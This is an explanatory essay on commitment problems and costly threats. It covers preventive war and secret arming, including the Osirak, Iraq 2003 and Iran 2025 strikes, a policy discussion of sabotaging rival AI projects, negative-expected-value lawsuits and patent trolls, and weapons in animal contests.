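The war leaves the rising state with only 50. Both states would be better off if the declining one received, for example, 100 now and 40 later. But once the rising state is strong, it has no reason to pay more than 20, and no court can enforce its earlier promise to pay 40. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later.

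Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept. It isn't afraid of being attacked, since nobody would fight in the second period. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait the same way. Control of more of the world's oil would have given Iraq considerable bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though Iraq was never going to invade it.

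Raising the declining state's cost of war does little to prevent the attack. If war cost it 20 instead of 10, attacking would be worth 120, but the best peace would fall to 110 because the rising state could offer less in the second period. The cost would have to exceed 40 to deter the attack. The rising state can do more by limiting its own rise. If it gave up enough strength to keep its rival's chance of winning just above 0.4, it could secure peace and keep almost 70. Fearon suggests that this explains the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to make matching gains.

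### How large and how fast

The attack also depends on who makes the offers. If the declining state made the offer in the second period, it could get 40 instead of 20, and peace would be worth 140. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that war breaks out regardless of who makes the offers if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from avoiding war. For patient states that divide a prize indefinitely, a war that destroys a fifth of the prize becomes unavoidable if one side's chance of winning is about to drop by more than 25 percentage points.

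The speed of the shift in power matters because the rising state can concede only so much in each period. Suppose the prize in the example lasted for three periods. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 after the first period, the best peace it could get would be worth 50 less to it than war. If the chance fell to 0.5 after the first period and to 0.3 after the second, the difference would be only 10.

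Powell shows that first-strike advantages and disputes over strategic territory can cause war in the same way. When striking first brings a large military advantage, a state that keeps talking shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. Conceding strategic territory can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns feared he would use the islands to demand more, and Finland and the Soviet Union fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

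The First World War is a common example of preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would support the Slavs in the Balkans so aggressively that Austria-Hungary might fall apart. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. But the fear did make Berlin more willing to risk a war.

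### Fighting to stop paying for arms

Rivals may also fight when neither is getting stronger. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that a victory today can bring compounding rewards, because the winner starts the next dispute in a better position. Rivals who settle give up the chance to gain that advantage. In Skaperdas's repeated model, they may also go to war so they can stop paying for arms.

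Powell finds this reasoning in a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two patient states must spend a larger share of their resources on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to attack.

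McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the effect of future arming costs in an experiment with 72 students. In each match, two players disputed a prize of 100 points per round, and each had to pay 30 for arms. They could split the prize, which left each with 20, or fight. They fought if either player chose to. A fight destroyed 30 points in the first round. In later rounds, the loser received nothing, while the winner took the whole prize and no longer paid for arms.

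After each round, the match continued with a known probability p. Settling saves the 30 points that a fight would destroy, but the pair then spends 60 points on arms in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so fighting has the higher expected payoff when p is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Matches settled |
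|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The players fought much more when the future mattered, as McBride and Skaperdas predicted. But raising the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 barely changed their choices, even though it increased the expected gain from fighting from 15 points to 75. The experiment also fixed the cost of arms and the terms of the settlement, and players chose only once per match. They couldn't disarm gradually or reward restraint, so the result doesn't show that such cooperation would fail. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that cooperation becomes more likely if wars between heavily armed rivals are also more destructive.

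Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, find that one side may want war even when there is no future to consider. They assume that war does extra damage to whatever the winner seizes from the loser. A poor state then has less reason to arm for a war than for a settlement, because much of its rich rival's wealth would be lost in the seizure. If war isn't too destructive overall, the rich state may gain by committing to war before either side arms, for example by refusing all negotiations. The poor state can sometimes prevent this by giving some of its own resources to the rich state in advance.

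### Arming in secret

A state can often choose whether to become stronger. Economic growth may shift power without anyone intending it, but a state has to decide to start a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival would see the programme and attack, the state does better not to start it. Visible build-ups that would provoke an attack should therefore be rare, and the danger comes from build-ups that a rival can't see.

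Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed this argument in 2014. Suppose that the rising state in the example now has to spend 20 on weapons to reduce its rival's second-period chance from 0.7 to 0.3. The first-period division is fixed at 80 for the declining state and 20 for the rising one. The declining state would get a total of 130 from attacking. If it doesn't attack and the rising state doesn't buy the weapons, it would get 60 in the second period, for a total of 140. If the rising state does buy them, the declining state's total would be only 100.

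If the declining state can see the weapons programme, it will attack only when there is one. The rising state would then get 30 if it built weapons and 60 if it didn't, so it doesn't build them and there is no war. But if the programme is hidden, neither state can follow a predictable policy. If the declining state never attacked, the rising state would build weapons and get 80 instead of 60. If the declining state always attacked, the rising state would save the 20 by not building them.

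In equilibrium, the rising state builds weapons a quarter of the time, which makes the declining state indifferent between attacking and accepting peace. The declining state attacks half of the time, which makes the rising state indifferent about building. Since the declining state can't tell whether its rival has built weapons, three quarters of its attacks are on a state that has built nothing. Both states would gain if the rising state could prove that it wasn't arming. Its ability to prove this depends on whether it can let others inspect its facilities without exposing other secrets.

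Two earlier models show that arms can lead to war even when neither side starts with an informational advantage. In Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori's 2008 model, states arm in secret before bargaining. They have an incentive to keep each other guessing, even though the uncertainty sometimes causes war. In a 2009 model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, states choose their arms at the same time, then see each other's arms before deciding whether to fight. A state that expects an unarmed rival may want to arm and attack, while one that expects an attack may want enough arms to deter it. When the losses from war are moderate, no predictable pair of choices is stable, and wars occur between states that turn out to be unequally armed.

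### Iraq and Iran

Attacks on suspected nuclear programmes are the closest real cases, but unlike the attacks in the examples above, an air strike usually delays the programme without settling the dispute. In the last example, the new weapons leave the declining state 40 worse off in the period after they are built. A strike that delays them by one period is therefore worth up to 40 to the attacker, but only if the target doesn't respond by working harder or hiding its programme better.

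Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started operating. The timing fits the theory, because the reactor would have been more dangerous to bomb once it contained radioactive fuel, and the Israeli government believed it would eventually provide plutonium for weapons. The attack's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is less clear. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack. After the bombing, Saddam Hussein began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which had brought Iraq close to being able to make a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

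This suggests that the attack accelerated Iraq's efforts, but nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. He had already shown interest in nuclear weapons, and an intact reactor would have given his scientists experience as well as material. Syria, by contrast, isn't known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But the civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to say whether the strike alone would have had a lasting effect.

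Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States said that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for these weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The model predicts this kind of mistaken attack when a state can't prove that it is unarmed. Saddam also had a reason to leave doubt, because he wanted Iran to think that Iraq might still have such weapons.

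But the model assumes that the attacker draws sensible conclusions from the evidence. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and, before the invasion, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. David Lake argued in 2010 that American leaders paid too little attention to the likely costs of the war and to information that contradicted their beliefs. Some of them also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Uncertainty about weapons made the invasion easier to justify, but it may not have been the main reason for it.

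Iran had pursued its nuclear programme much more openly. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, Iran gradually expanded its enrichment, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. This shortened the time it would need to build a bomb and gave it something to trade in negotiations. By June 2025, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it had about 440 kilograms of this material, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

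Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The theory helps explain the timing of Israel's attack. Iran was close to a capability that would have changed the balance of power, and Israel had a temporary advantage because its earlier strikes had damaged Iran's air defences and weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah. Iran may have intended its build-up as leverage, but the build-up also made Iran a more urgent target. The same facts are also consistent with Israel simply seeing a good opportunity to weaken an enemy.

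A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer verify where its enriched uranium was. The strikes destroyed equipment but also made any remaining programme harder to observe. In the hidden-arming model, this makes further attacks more likely, including mistaken ones.

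### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of AI far more capable than humans could dominate all others, and that its rivals would act before this happened. The rivals could first spy on the project, then secretly disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, and finally attack its data centres openly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe the major powers are already in this standoff, and they want states to make it more stable by, for example, stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building large data centres away from cities.

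The proposal addresses a real commitment problem. A state close to such a breakthrough could promise to share the benefits, but its rivals would have little way to enforce that promise afterwards. If every state expects sabotage, none should attempt the breakthrough, just as the rising state doesn't build weapons in the version of the example where its buildup is visible.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it seems. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when its intentions and progress are still uncertain. Large data centres are hard to hide, but satellite images don't show what a company is training in them, and an improvement in algorithms may leave no physical trace. There is also no agreed point at which an ordinary commercial project becomes a bid for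 dominance. With poor information, states could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Sabotage may also bring only a short delay. Developers can copy a model's code and trained parameters to another site, whereas a reactor takes years to replace. Developers that expect attacks have reason to spread their work across many locations and keep it secret, as Iraq did after Osirak. This would make the standoff less stable over time. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the largest training runs need so many specialised chips and so much electricity that rivals could still find and disrupt them. That is more plausible for the biggest projects than for smaller ones that build on their results.

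A threat to attack an AI project is also hard to make credible. Israel could bomb Osirak without risking its own destruction, but a missile strike on a data centre in the United States or China might start a war between nuclear powers. A government would carry out the threat only if it considered the AI project more dangerous than the risk of war. Secret cyberattacks are less likely to lead to war but also less likely to stop a well-defended project.

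Whether the threat is needed at all depends on how quickly an advantage in AI would turn into military or economic power. If a leading state could convert a few months' lead into lasting dominance, the shift in power would be large and rapid enough to meet Powell's condition. If the advantage grew slowly and rivals could copy most of it, the leader could offer better terms at each stage, and its rivals would have much less reason to attack.

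## Can a threat that would lose money still win a settlement?

A threat to bomb a data centre is hard to believe when the attack might start a nuclear war. Many threats to sue are also hard to believe, because going to trial would lose the plaintiff money. Suppose a farmer claims that whey from the cheese-maker's dairy has polluted a stream. A court would award the farmer 80 on average, again in thousands of dollars, and a trial would cost each side 100. This is a *negative-expected-value suit*, one that would cost the plaintiff more to pursue to judgment than it would win on average.

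Backward induction suggests that the cheese-maker should pay nothing to settle, even though a trial would cost it 180 in total. If it refuses, the farmer can either drop the case or go to trial and lose 20. The farmer will therefore drop it, and the cheese-maker will never have to pay the 180. Rasmusen (1996), in *Nuisance Suits*, calls it a misconception that a plaintiff can extract a settlement simply because a trial would be more expensive for the defendant.

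### Why a defendant might pay

This reasoning assumes that refusing is free. In practice, a defendant who ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default, so the defendant has to pay for some defence before the plaintiff decides whether to continue. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) gives an example in which filing a claim costs $25 and a defence costs $200. Going to trial would then cost the plaintiff another $100, for a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000.

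The plaintiff would never pay $100 to win an average of $10, and the defendant knows this. The defendant would still do best to pay a demand of $180, because ignoring the claim would cost it $1,000 and making the plaintiff give up would cost it $200. Rosenberg and Shavell let the plaintiff make a final demand, which can therefore be as high as $200. If the two sides split the $200 equally instead, the settlement would be $100, four times the cost of filing.

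Early defence costs probably explain only some of these settlements. Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, objects that in a great many cases the defendant has to spend very little before the plaintiff must start spending too. His own explanation is that the defendant may not know whether the plaintiff would go to trial.

Suppose the cheese-maker doesn't know how much harm the pollution did. The farmer knows what a court would award, but to the cheese-maker any amount between 0 and 400 is equally likely. A trial still costs each side 100, so a farmer who would win less than 100 will drop the case if the cheese-maker offers nothing. The cheese-maker can make one offer:

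| Offer | Claims that end without a trial | Cheese-maker's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 262.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 250 |
| 200 | 75% | 262.5 |

The best offer is 100. The quarter of farmers who would never have gone to trial also receive it, because the cheese-maker can't tell them from the others.

This hurts farmers with strong claims. If everyone with a claim worth less than 100 stayed away, the cheese-maker would offer 200, and only a third of the remaining farmers would go to trial. With the weak claims mixed in, two thirds of those same farmers do. Bebchuk proves the general result that weak suits lower the offers that plaintiffs with strong cases receive and send more of those cases to trial.

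The defendant may also be unsure whether the plaintiff would go to trial out of spite. If one farmer in ten would do so whatever the cost, a cheese-maker who refuses to settle has a one-in-ten chance of losing 180. The cheese-maker would pay up to 18 to avoid that risk, so every farmer has a reason to act spiteful.

### Costs paid in stages

In *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, Lucian Bebchuk (1996) later found that a plaintiff might win a settlement even if both sides know everything about the case and neither has to spend first. His argument starts from the fact that the parties pay for litigation over time.

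In the earlier example of the claim worth 80, suppose that each side pays its 100 in two stages of 50, with a chance to settle before each. Once both have paid for the first stage, the farmer gains 30 by spending another 50 to win 80, so the threat to continue is credible. Continuing would cost the cheese-maker 130, and splitting the difference between 30 and 130 equally gives a settlement of 80.

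At the start, the farmer can therefore spend 50 to reach a settlement of 80, again for a net gain of 30. The cheese-maker would again lose 130, its own 50 plus the settlement of 80.

| When they bargain | Farmer gets by going on | Cheese-maker pays if farmer goes on | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 80 − 50 = 30 | 80 + 50 = 130 | 80 |
| Before the first stage | 80 − 50 = 30 | 80 + 50 = 130 | 80 |

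They settle for 80 before either has spent anything. If the whole 100 fell due at once, the farmer would get nothing.

Splitting the same cost into smaller stages makes weaker claims credible. With two stages of 50, a claim worth 40 fails because the farmer would not pay 50 for the last stage. With four stages of 25, every stage is worth paying for and the claim settles for 40. A companion paper, *On Divisibility and Credibility* (Bebchuk 1996), shows that dividing the costs more finely can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

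The result depends heavily on how the parties bargain. Bebchuk assumes that before each stage one side, chosen at random, makes an offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, let the parties make counter-offers instead. Before the second stage, the cheese-maker can answer any demand with an offer of 30. The farmer would get no more than that by going on to the second stage, and the cheese-maker loses nothing by haggling. They therefore settle for 30, as the outside-option principle predicts. But the farmer would have to spend 50 to reach that settlement, so the farmer never starts.

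Schwartz and Wickelgren are right that real negotiators can make counteroffers as well as accept or refuse. The equal split is more plausible when a court deadline leaves one side time only to accept or refuse. Whether Bebchuk's mechanism works therefore depends on timing, and it may not work in every expensive lawsuit.

A suit can also become credible because the parties learn something along the way. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009), a review, lists this as one of six explanations. Suppose the first 50 the farmer spends pays for tests that will show whether the farmer would win 160 or nothing, with equal chances. The farmer can drop the case after a bad result and gain 110 by continuing after a good one. The tests are therefore worth 55 on average, more than they cost. This threat is credible even if the cheese-maker never offers more than the farmer could get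 in court.

### Paying lawyers in advance

A plaintiff whose costs aren't already spread over stages can get the same effect by paying some of them early. Suppose again that a trial costs the farmer 100 all at once. The farmer pays a lawyer a non-refundable 30 before approaching the cheese-maker, which leaves 70 to pay at trial. Going to trial would now gain the farmer 10 and cost the cheese-maker 180, so they settle halfway between, at 95. The farmer nets 65 after the lawyer's 30, whereas without the early payment the threat of a trial would not have been credible.

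Rasmusen notes that this reverses the usual business advice to delay payments. But the farmer should prepay just over 20, enough to make the trial worthwhile, and no more, because each further dollar raises the settlement by only fifty cents.

In Schwartz and Wickelgren's bargaining model, the cheese-maker would offer only 10 and the farmer would lose money on the lawyer. Prepayment can still work if one payment supports several threats. A plaintiff who has already paid the full 100 could get 80 from one defendant and then 80 from the next, because the lawyer never had to go to trial. Salaried lawyers have the same effect, but only if their employer has no better use for their time.

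Defendants can prepare too. In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, a company that already has a defence ready can answer the claim at little extra cost, so the plaintiff can extract little. Preparing this way for a single claim would be pointless, because the defence costs as much as the settlement it avoids, but it makes more sense against many similar claims. Rosenberg and Shavell suppose that a company expects 1,000 suits. Establishing the facts the suits share costs $20,000, and defending each one costs another $50. The defence then costs an average of $70 per suit, and plaintiffs who would have to spend more than that to file don't sue. Such a company may also gain by refusing to settle with anyone.

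Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed a remedy that requires no spending. *A Solution to the Problem of Nuisance Suits* (2004) proposes letting a defendant ask the court not to enforce any settlement. A plaintiff who is unwilling to go to trial then has nothing to gain and withdraws, or never files. In the staged example, the farmer would not sue, because winning 80 would require spending the full 100. But a farmer who had already prepaid 30 would go to trial, since only 70 would remain to be spent, so the cheese-maker would not want to rule out a settlement. The option protects defendants best if they can use it before the plaintiff has sunk any costs.

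Staged costs may help defendants even more than plaintiffs. Schwartz and Wickelgren consider a claim worth 200 and a defence that would cut its value to 100 but cost each side 140. The defence costs the defendant more than it saves, so the defendant wouldn't use it if the costs came all at once. But if the costs come in two stages of 70, then after the first stage the defendant will spend another 70 to save 100. The plaintiff would then get only 100 − 70 = 30 from continuing, so the defendant offers 30 to settle. Since the plaintiff would have to spend 70 on the first stage to get that offer, the plaintiff drops the claim at the start.

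### Patents as a stock of threats

Companies can also accumulate threats long before any dispute. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, so a company with a large portfolio can threaten many lawsuits. These threats may deter a rival from suing or persuade the rival to license its own patents cheaply.

American semiconductor firms built up such stocks of patents from the mid-1980s. *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) covers 95 of these firms from 1979 to 1995. In surveys, the industry's research managers had ranked patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. Yet between 1982 and 1992, patents per million dollars of research spending doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.6.

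Hall and Ziedonis attribute much of the increase to a change in the law. In 1982 the United States created an appeals court for patent cases, which tended to side with patent owners. In 1986 a court barred Kodak from selling instant cameras because they infringed Polaroid's patents, and Polaroid later won almost $1 billion in damages. Texas Instruments enforced its chip patents in court in 1985 and 1986, which allowed it to charge other firms higher royalties. By the mid-1990s a chip factory cost over $1 billion and was out of date in little more than five years. A manufacturer that had sunk this much into a factory could lose millions of dollars if it closed for a week, which made the manufacturer an easy target for hold-up.

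Managers at the manufacturers described patents as bargaining chips. One firm increased its applications from around 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 while its research budget stayed fairly stable, largely by patenting inventions it already had. Some negotiators bargained by counting the patents on each side, which rewards firms for patenting trivial inventions. Many of these negotiations ended in cross-licences, in which each firm lets the other use its patents. As in an arms race, if two rivals both double their patents, neither gets better terms, but both have paid legal fees.

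The statistics support this account. Among 34 established firms, those with 10 per cent more plant and equipment per worker obtained about 6 per cent more patents between 1989 and 1993, other things equal. There was no such relationship between 1979 and 1983. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner had concluded in an earlier study of American industry that research was simply becoming more productive, but that wouldn't explain why firms with the most to lose from a shutdown increased their patenting most. The evidence is still indirect. It covers firms that mainly made chips, leaves out large patent owners such as IBM and Toshiba, and doesn't show how much the portfolios improved anyone's licensing terms.

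Some of the new patents had nothing to do with bargaining. Firms that designed chips but owned no factories used patents mainly to keep out direct competitors and attract investors. Design firms founded after 1982 obtained almost five times as many patents as otherwise similar firms.

### Firms that only sue

A defensive patent portfolio works by threatening the other side's products, so it is useless against a *non-practising entity*, a company that owns patents but makes no products. Critics call such companies patent trolls.

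*Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) examines whom non-practising entities sue. Pacific Standard's *How to Kill a Patent Troll* reports its main finding, that firms with the most cash had about a 16 per cent chance of facing such a suit, roughly double the usual rate. Their chance of facing a patent suit from a company that makes products was below 5 per cent. Non-practising entities were also more likely to sue firms that had small legal teams or were already fighting other lawsuits. Those firms would find a defence more expensive, so Rosenberg and Shavell's model would predict this pattern.

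Suing defendants with cash doesn't by itself prove that the claims were weak, since any sensible plaintiff prefers a defendant who can pay. But *Patent Trolls* also finds that the trolls were about as likely to pursue cash from a part of the business unrelated to the alleged infringement as cash from a related part. Cash was not a major factor in patent suits by companies such as IBM and Intel. After settling with trolls or losing to them, the targets substantially reduced their innovative activity.

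The results fit opportunism on average, but they don't show which suits would have lost money at trial or distinguish early defence costs from the other explanations. Rasmusen complained in 1996 that economists had done little to find out which explanation was most common in practice.

### Valid claims that cost too much to enforce

Some plaintiffs are in the right even though a trial would cost them more than they could expect to win. Rosenberg and Shavell give the example of a plaintiff who has a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 but would have to spend $250 on a trial. The claim is worth $210 on average. If plaintiffs could win settlements only by credibly threatening to go to trial, the defendant could ignore this claim and go on causing the same harm to others. But because a defence would cost the defendant $200, the plaintiff can settle for up to that amount, which is close to what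 the claim is worth.

A small inventor might similarly sell a valid patent to a company that can afford to enforce it. In Cohen and colleagues' model, such lawsuits can reduce infringement and support small inventors. If that were the main effect, some of the money should reach inventors, but Cohen and colleagues find no sign that much of it does. They also find no increase in innovation in the industries where these companies are most active. Individual inventors may still have benefited.

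In economic theory, there can be either too many lawsuits or too few. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, points out that plaintiffs ignore the legal costs they impose on defendants, which leads to too many suits. They also ignore the benefit to others when the prospect of a lawsuit makes people more careful, which leads to too few. Settlement also has opposing effects on deterrence, according to Shavell (2026) in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, because it encourages more people to sue but makes being sued less expensive.

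Threats based on defence costs are clearly a problem because they reward good and bad claims alike. The plaintiff with a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000 has a claim worth $10 but can also settle for up to $200. Letting the defendant bar settlements would stop both plaintiffs, since neither would go to trial.

Making the loser pay both sides' costs, as in England, separates the weak claim from the strong one. The defendant can fight the weak claim and recover the $200. The plaintiff with the strong claim now expects to win $210 and has a 30 per cent chance of owing $450 in costs, or $135 on average, so a trial is worthwhile and the plaintiff can demand the full $300.

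Rosenberg and Shavell do not recommend the rule, partly because it might increase total litigation. With these costs, it would also make plaintiffs less willing to go to trial whenever their chance of winning was below about 44 per cent, including some who were in the right. Even the plaintiff with the strong claim might be unwilling to risk $450 for $300.

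## Why do animals grow costly weapons?

Firms collect patents and states buy missiles because people in them expect disputes. Animals don't plan for negotiations, but natural selection can still favour weapons that mostly make rivals back down. For example, if horned male dung beetles win more mates and their sons inherit the horns, horned males become more common in each generation.

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) analysed contests between animals using the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*. When most of a population follows such a strategy, animals that follow a rare alternative cannot leave more offspring than the rest. Animals inherit the strategy, so they don't have to reason backward from a rival's next move.

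### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that he invented the Hawk-Dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe the version with two strategies. Two animals want the same prize, such as a territory. A hawk attacks and fights until its rival retreats or one of them is injured. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. When two doves meet, each has an equal chance of winning.

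Suppose the prize is worth 40 and an injury costs 100, both measured in reproductive success. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 100, so each averages −30. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

In a population of doves, a rare hawk gets 40 from each contest while the doves get 20, so hawks multiply. In a population of hawks, a rare dove gets nothing while the hawks average −30, so doves multiply. The two do equally well when the share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, here 40 per cent. A hawk then averages 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40 = 12, and a dove averages 0.6 × 20 = 12.

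If none of the animals fought, their average payoff would be 20. The loss comes from the 16 per cent of contests in which two hawks meet. Selection doesn't remove it, because a single hawk in a peaceful population would leave more offspring than its neighbours. The loss is smaller when fights are more dangerous. If an injury lowered an animal's payoff by 200, only 20 per cent of the animals would be hawks and the average would rise to 16.

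Many animals hold back even when they fight. Males of many snake species, for instance, wrestle without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price showed that this restraint can benefit the individual, whereas biologists used to explain it as good for the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for winning and −100 for a serious injury. In a population of "Retaliators", which fight dangerously only after an attack, each Retaliator averaged 29 points and a rare Hawk averaged −18.1.

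Retaliation in this simulation would fail the credibility test that many threats to sue fail. Against a Hawk, a Retaliator averaged −22.3, while a "Mouse", which flees from any attack, averaged 19.5. Retaliation survives because the animals inherit it and Hawks are too rare for these losses to matter much. Mice do as well as Retaliators when nobody attacks, so their numbers can grow. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, animals that occasionally try a dangerous attack do better than plain Retaliators.

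The restraint also depends on how quickly a weapon disables its victim. In the simulation, each dangerous attack had a 10 per cent chance of causing serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price note that at 90 per cent, striking first would be advantageous and the Hawk strategy would become stable. A first-strike advantage can lead states to war in a similar way. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) adds that animals risk more when the prize is valuable compared with the rest of their lives.

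### Winning without a fight

Contests can be wasteful even if the animals can't hurt each other. In a second model by Maynard Smith and Price, the animal that displays longer wins, and both bear a cost that grows with the length of the contest. No fixed limit on how long to continue is stable, because an animal that held out slightly longer would always win. The stable strategy is to give up at an unpredictable moment, continuing beyond a cost of x with probability e^(−x/V), where V is the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 40, the contest costs each animal 20 on average, and the two costs together equal the value of the prize.

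A visible difference between the rivals can prevent this waste. Suppose that in the Hawk-Dove game, the first animal to find a territory always fights for it and a latecomer always leaves. A latecomer that fought would average −30, so it does better to leave. If each animal arrives first half of the time, they all average the full 20.

Strength can settle contests in a similar way. In 1974 Geoff Parker introduced the term *resource-holding power* for an animal's fighting ability, which includes its size and weapons. Parker (2019) writes in *So we all choose our own assessment rules* that decisions in a contest may depend on both rivals' fighting ability and on what the prize is worth to each.

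Suppose the stronger animal would win a fight 80 per cent of the time. Fighting is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 to it and 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 100 = −72 to its rival. The stronger animal would rather fight than retreat, so the weaker one does best to leave at once. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that the reverse custom, in which the stronger animal gives way, can also be stable, but with these payoffs it isn't stable if the stronger animal's chance of winning exceeds 71 per cent.

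Weapons can spread this way even if nobody uses them. Suppose that horns cost 5 per contest to grow and carry, and give a male an 80 per cent chance of beating a hornless rival. Equally armed males let the first to arrive keep the territory. Each male's average payoff is then:

| | Rival without horns | Rival with horns |
|---|---|---|
| No horns | 20 | 0 |
| Horns | 35 | 15 |

A male does better with horns whether or not his rivals have them, so horns spread through the population. Once every male has horns, no male wins more often than he would if none had them, and each gets 15 instead of 20.

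Rival animals often can't tell immediately which of them is stronger. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modelled contests as a series of trials, such as displays or bouts of pushing. Each trial uses energy and risks injury, but gives the rivals a better idea of their relative strength, and an animal withdraws when it is sure enough that it is weaker. Contests between badly mismatched rivals therefore end early, and the longest and most harmful contests are between close matches.

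Some animals respond to their rivals' strength. When two funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they shake it. The shaking reveals which spider is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. Researchers have made likely losers win by gluing small lead weights to their backs. *Dung fly struggles* finds that dung flies also respond to the value of the prize. A male guarding a female resists a rival less when she has fewer eggs left to lay. Attackers seem unable to judge how many eggs she has left, and persist equally long regardless.

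But *All by myself*, a meta-analysis of animal contests by Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, found stronger support for models in which each animal continues until it reaches its own limit. An animal with a large weapon could still win such a contest by exhausting or hurting its rival sooner, but the sight of the weapon would matter less.

### What weapons cost and what they win

Emlen (2001), in *Costs and the Diversification of Exaggerated Animal Structures*, measured how much horns reduce the size of other body parts in three species of dung beetle. Males in most dung beetle species use their horns to keep rivals out of tunnels that contain females. As a beetle develops, its horns take resources from nearby body parts, so which parts end up smaller depends on where the horns grow. Horns at the front of the head reduced the mass of the antennae by up to 25 per cent in one species, horns at the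 back of the head reduced the area of the eyes by up to 20 per cent in another, and horns on the thorax reduced the weight of the wings by up to 28 per cent in a third.

If these drawbacks affect evolution, horns that shrink the eyes should be less common in beetles that fly at night. Emlen compared 161 species and found large horns at the back of the head in 24 per cent of nocturnal species and 57 per cent of diurnal ones. Horns in other places were about equally common in both groups. This is good evidence that the drawbacks of weapons influence which ones evolve, although Emlen did not measure how much the smaller eyes impaired sight. His test also treated the species as independent, but closely related beetles may have similar horns because they share an ancestor.

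Experiments give more direct evidence that weapons hinder the animals that carry them. *Horn possession reduces maneuverability in the horn-polyphenic beetle, Onthophagus nigriventris* reports that males moved better through tunnels after researchers removed their horns, and worse again after the researchers reattached the horns.

However, some large weapons seem to burden their owners very little. *Evaluating the costs of a sexually selected weapon* (McCullough and Emlen, 2013) found that the giant horns of the rhinoceros beetle *Trypoxylus dichotomus* did not impair flight, stunt other body parts, weaken the immune response or reduce survival in the field. An arms race between these beetles would therefore waste much less than one between dung beetles.

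The benefits also vary between species. *Overcoming mechanical adversity in extreme hindleg weapons* studied *Sagra femorata*, a beetle whose males fight with enlarged hind legs. Males with the larger legs won 69 per cent of contests. If the prize were worth 40, winning 69 rather than 50 per cent of the time would add about 8 to the average gain per contest. Contests also escalated less when the difference in leg size was greater, which suggests that the legs work as signals as well as weapons.

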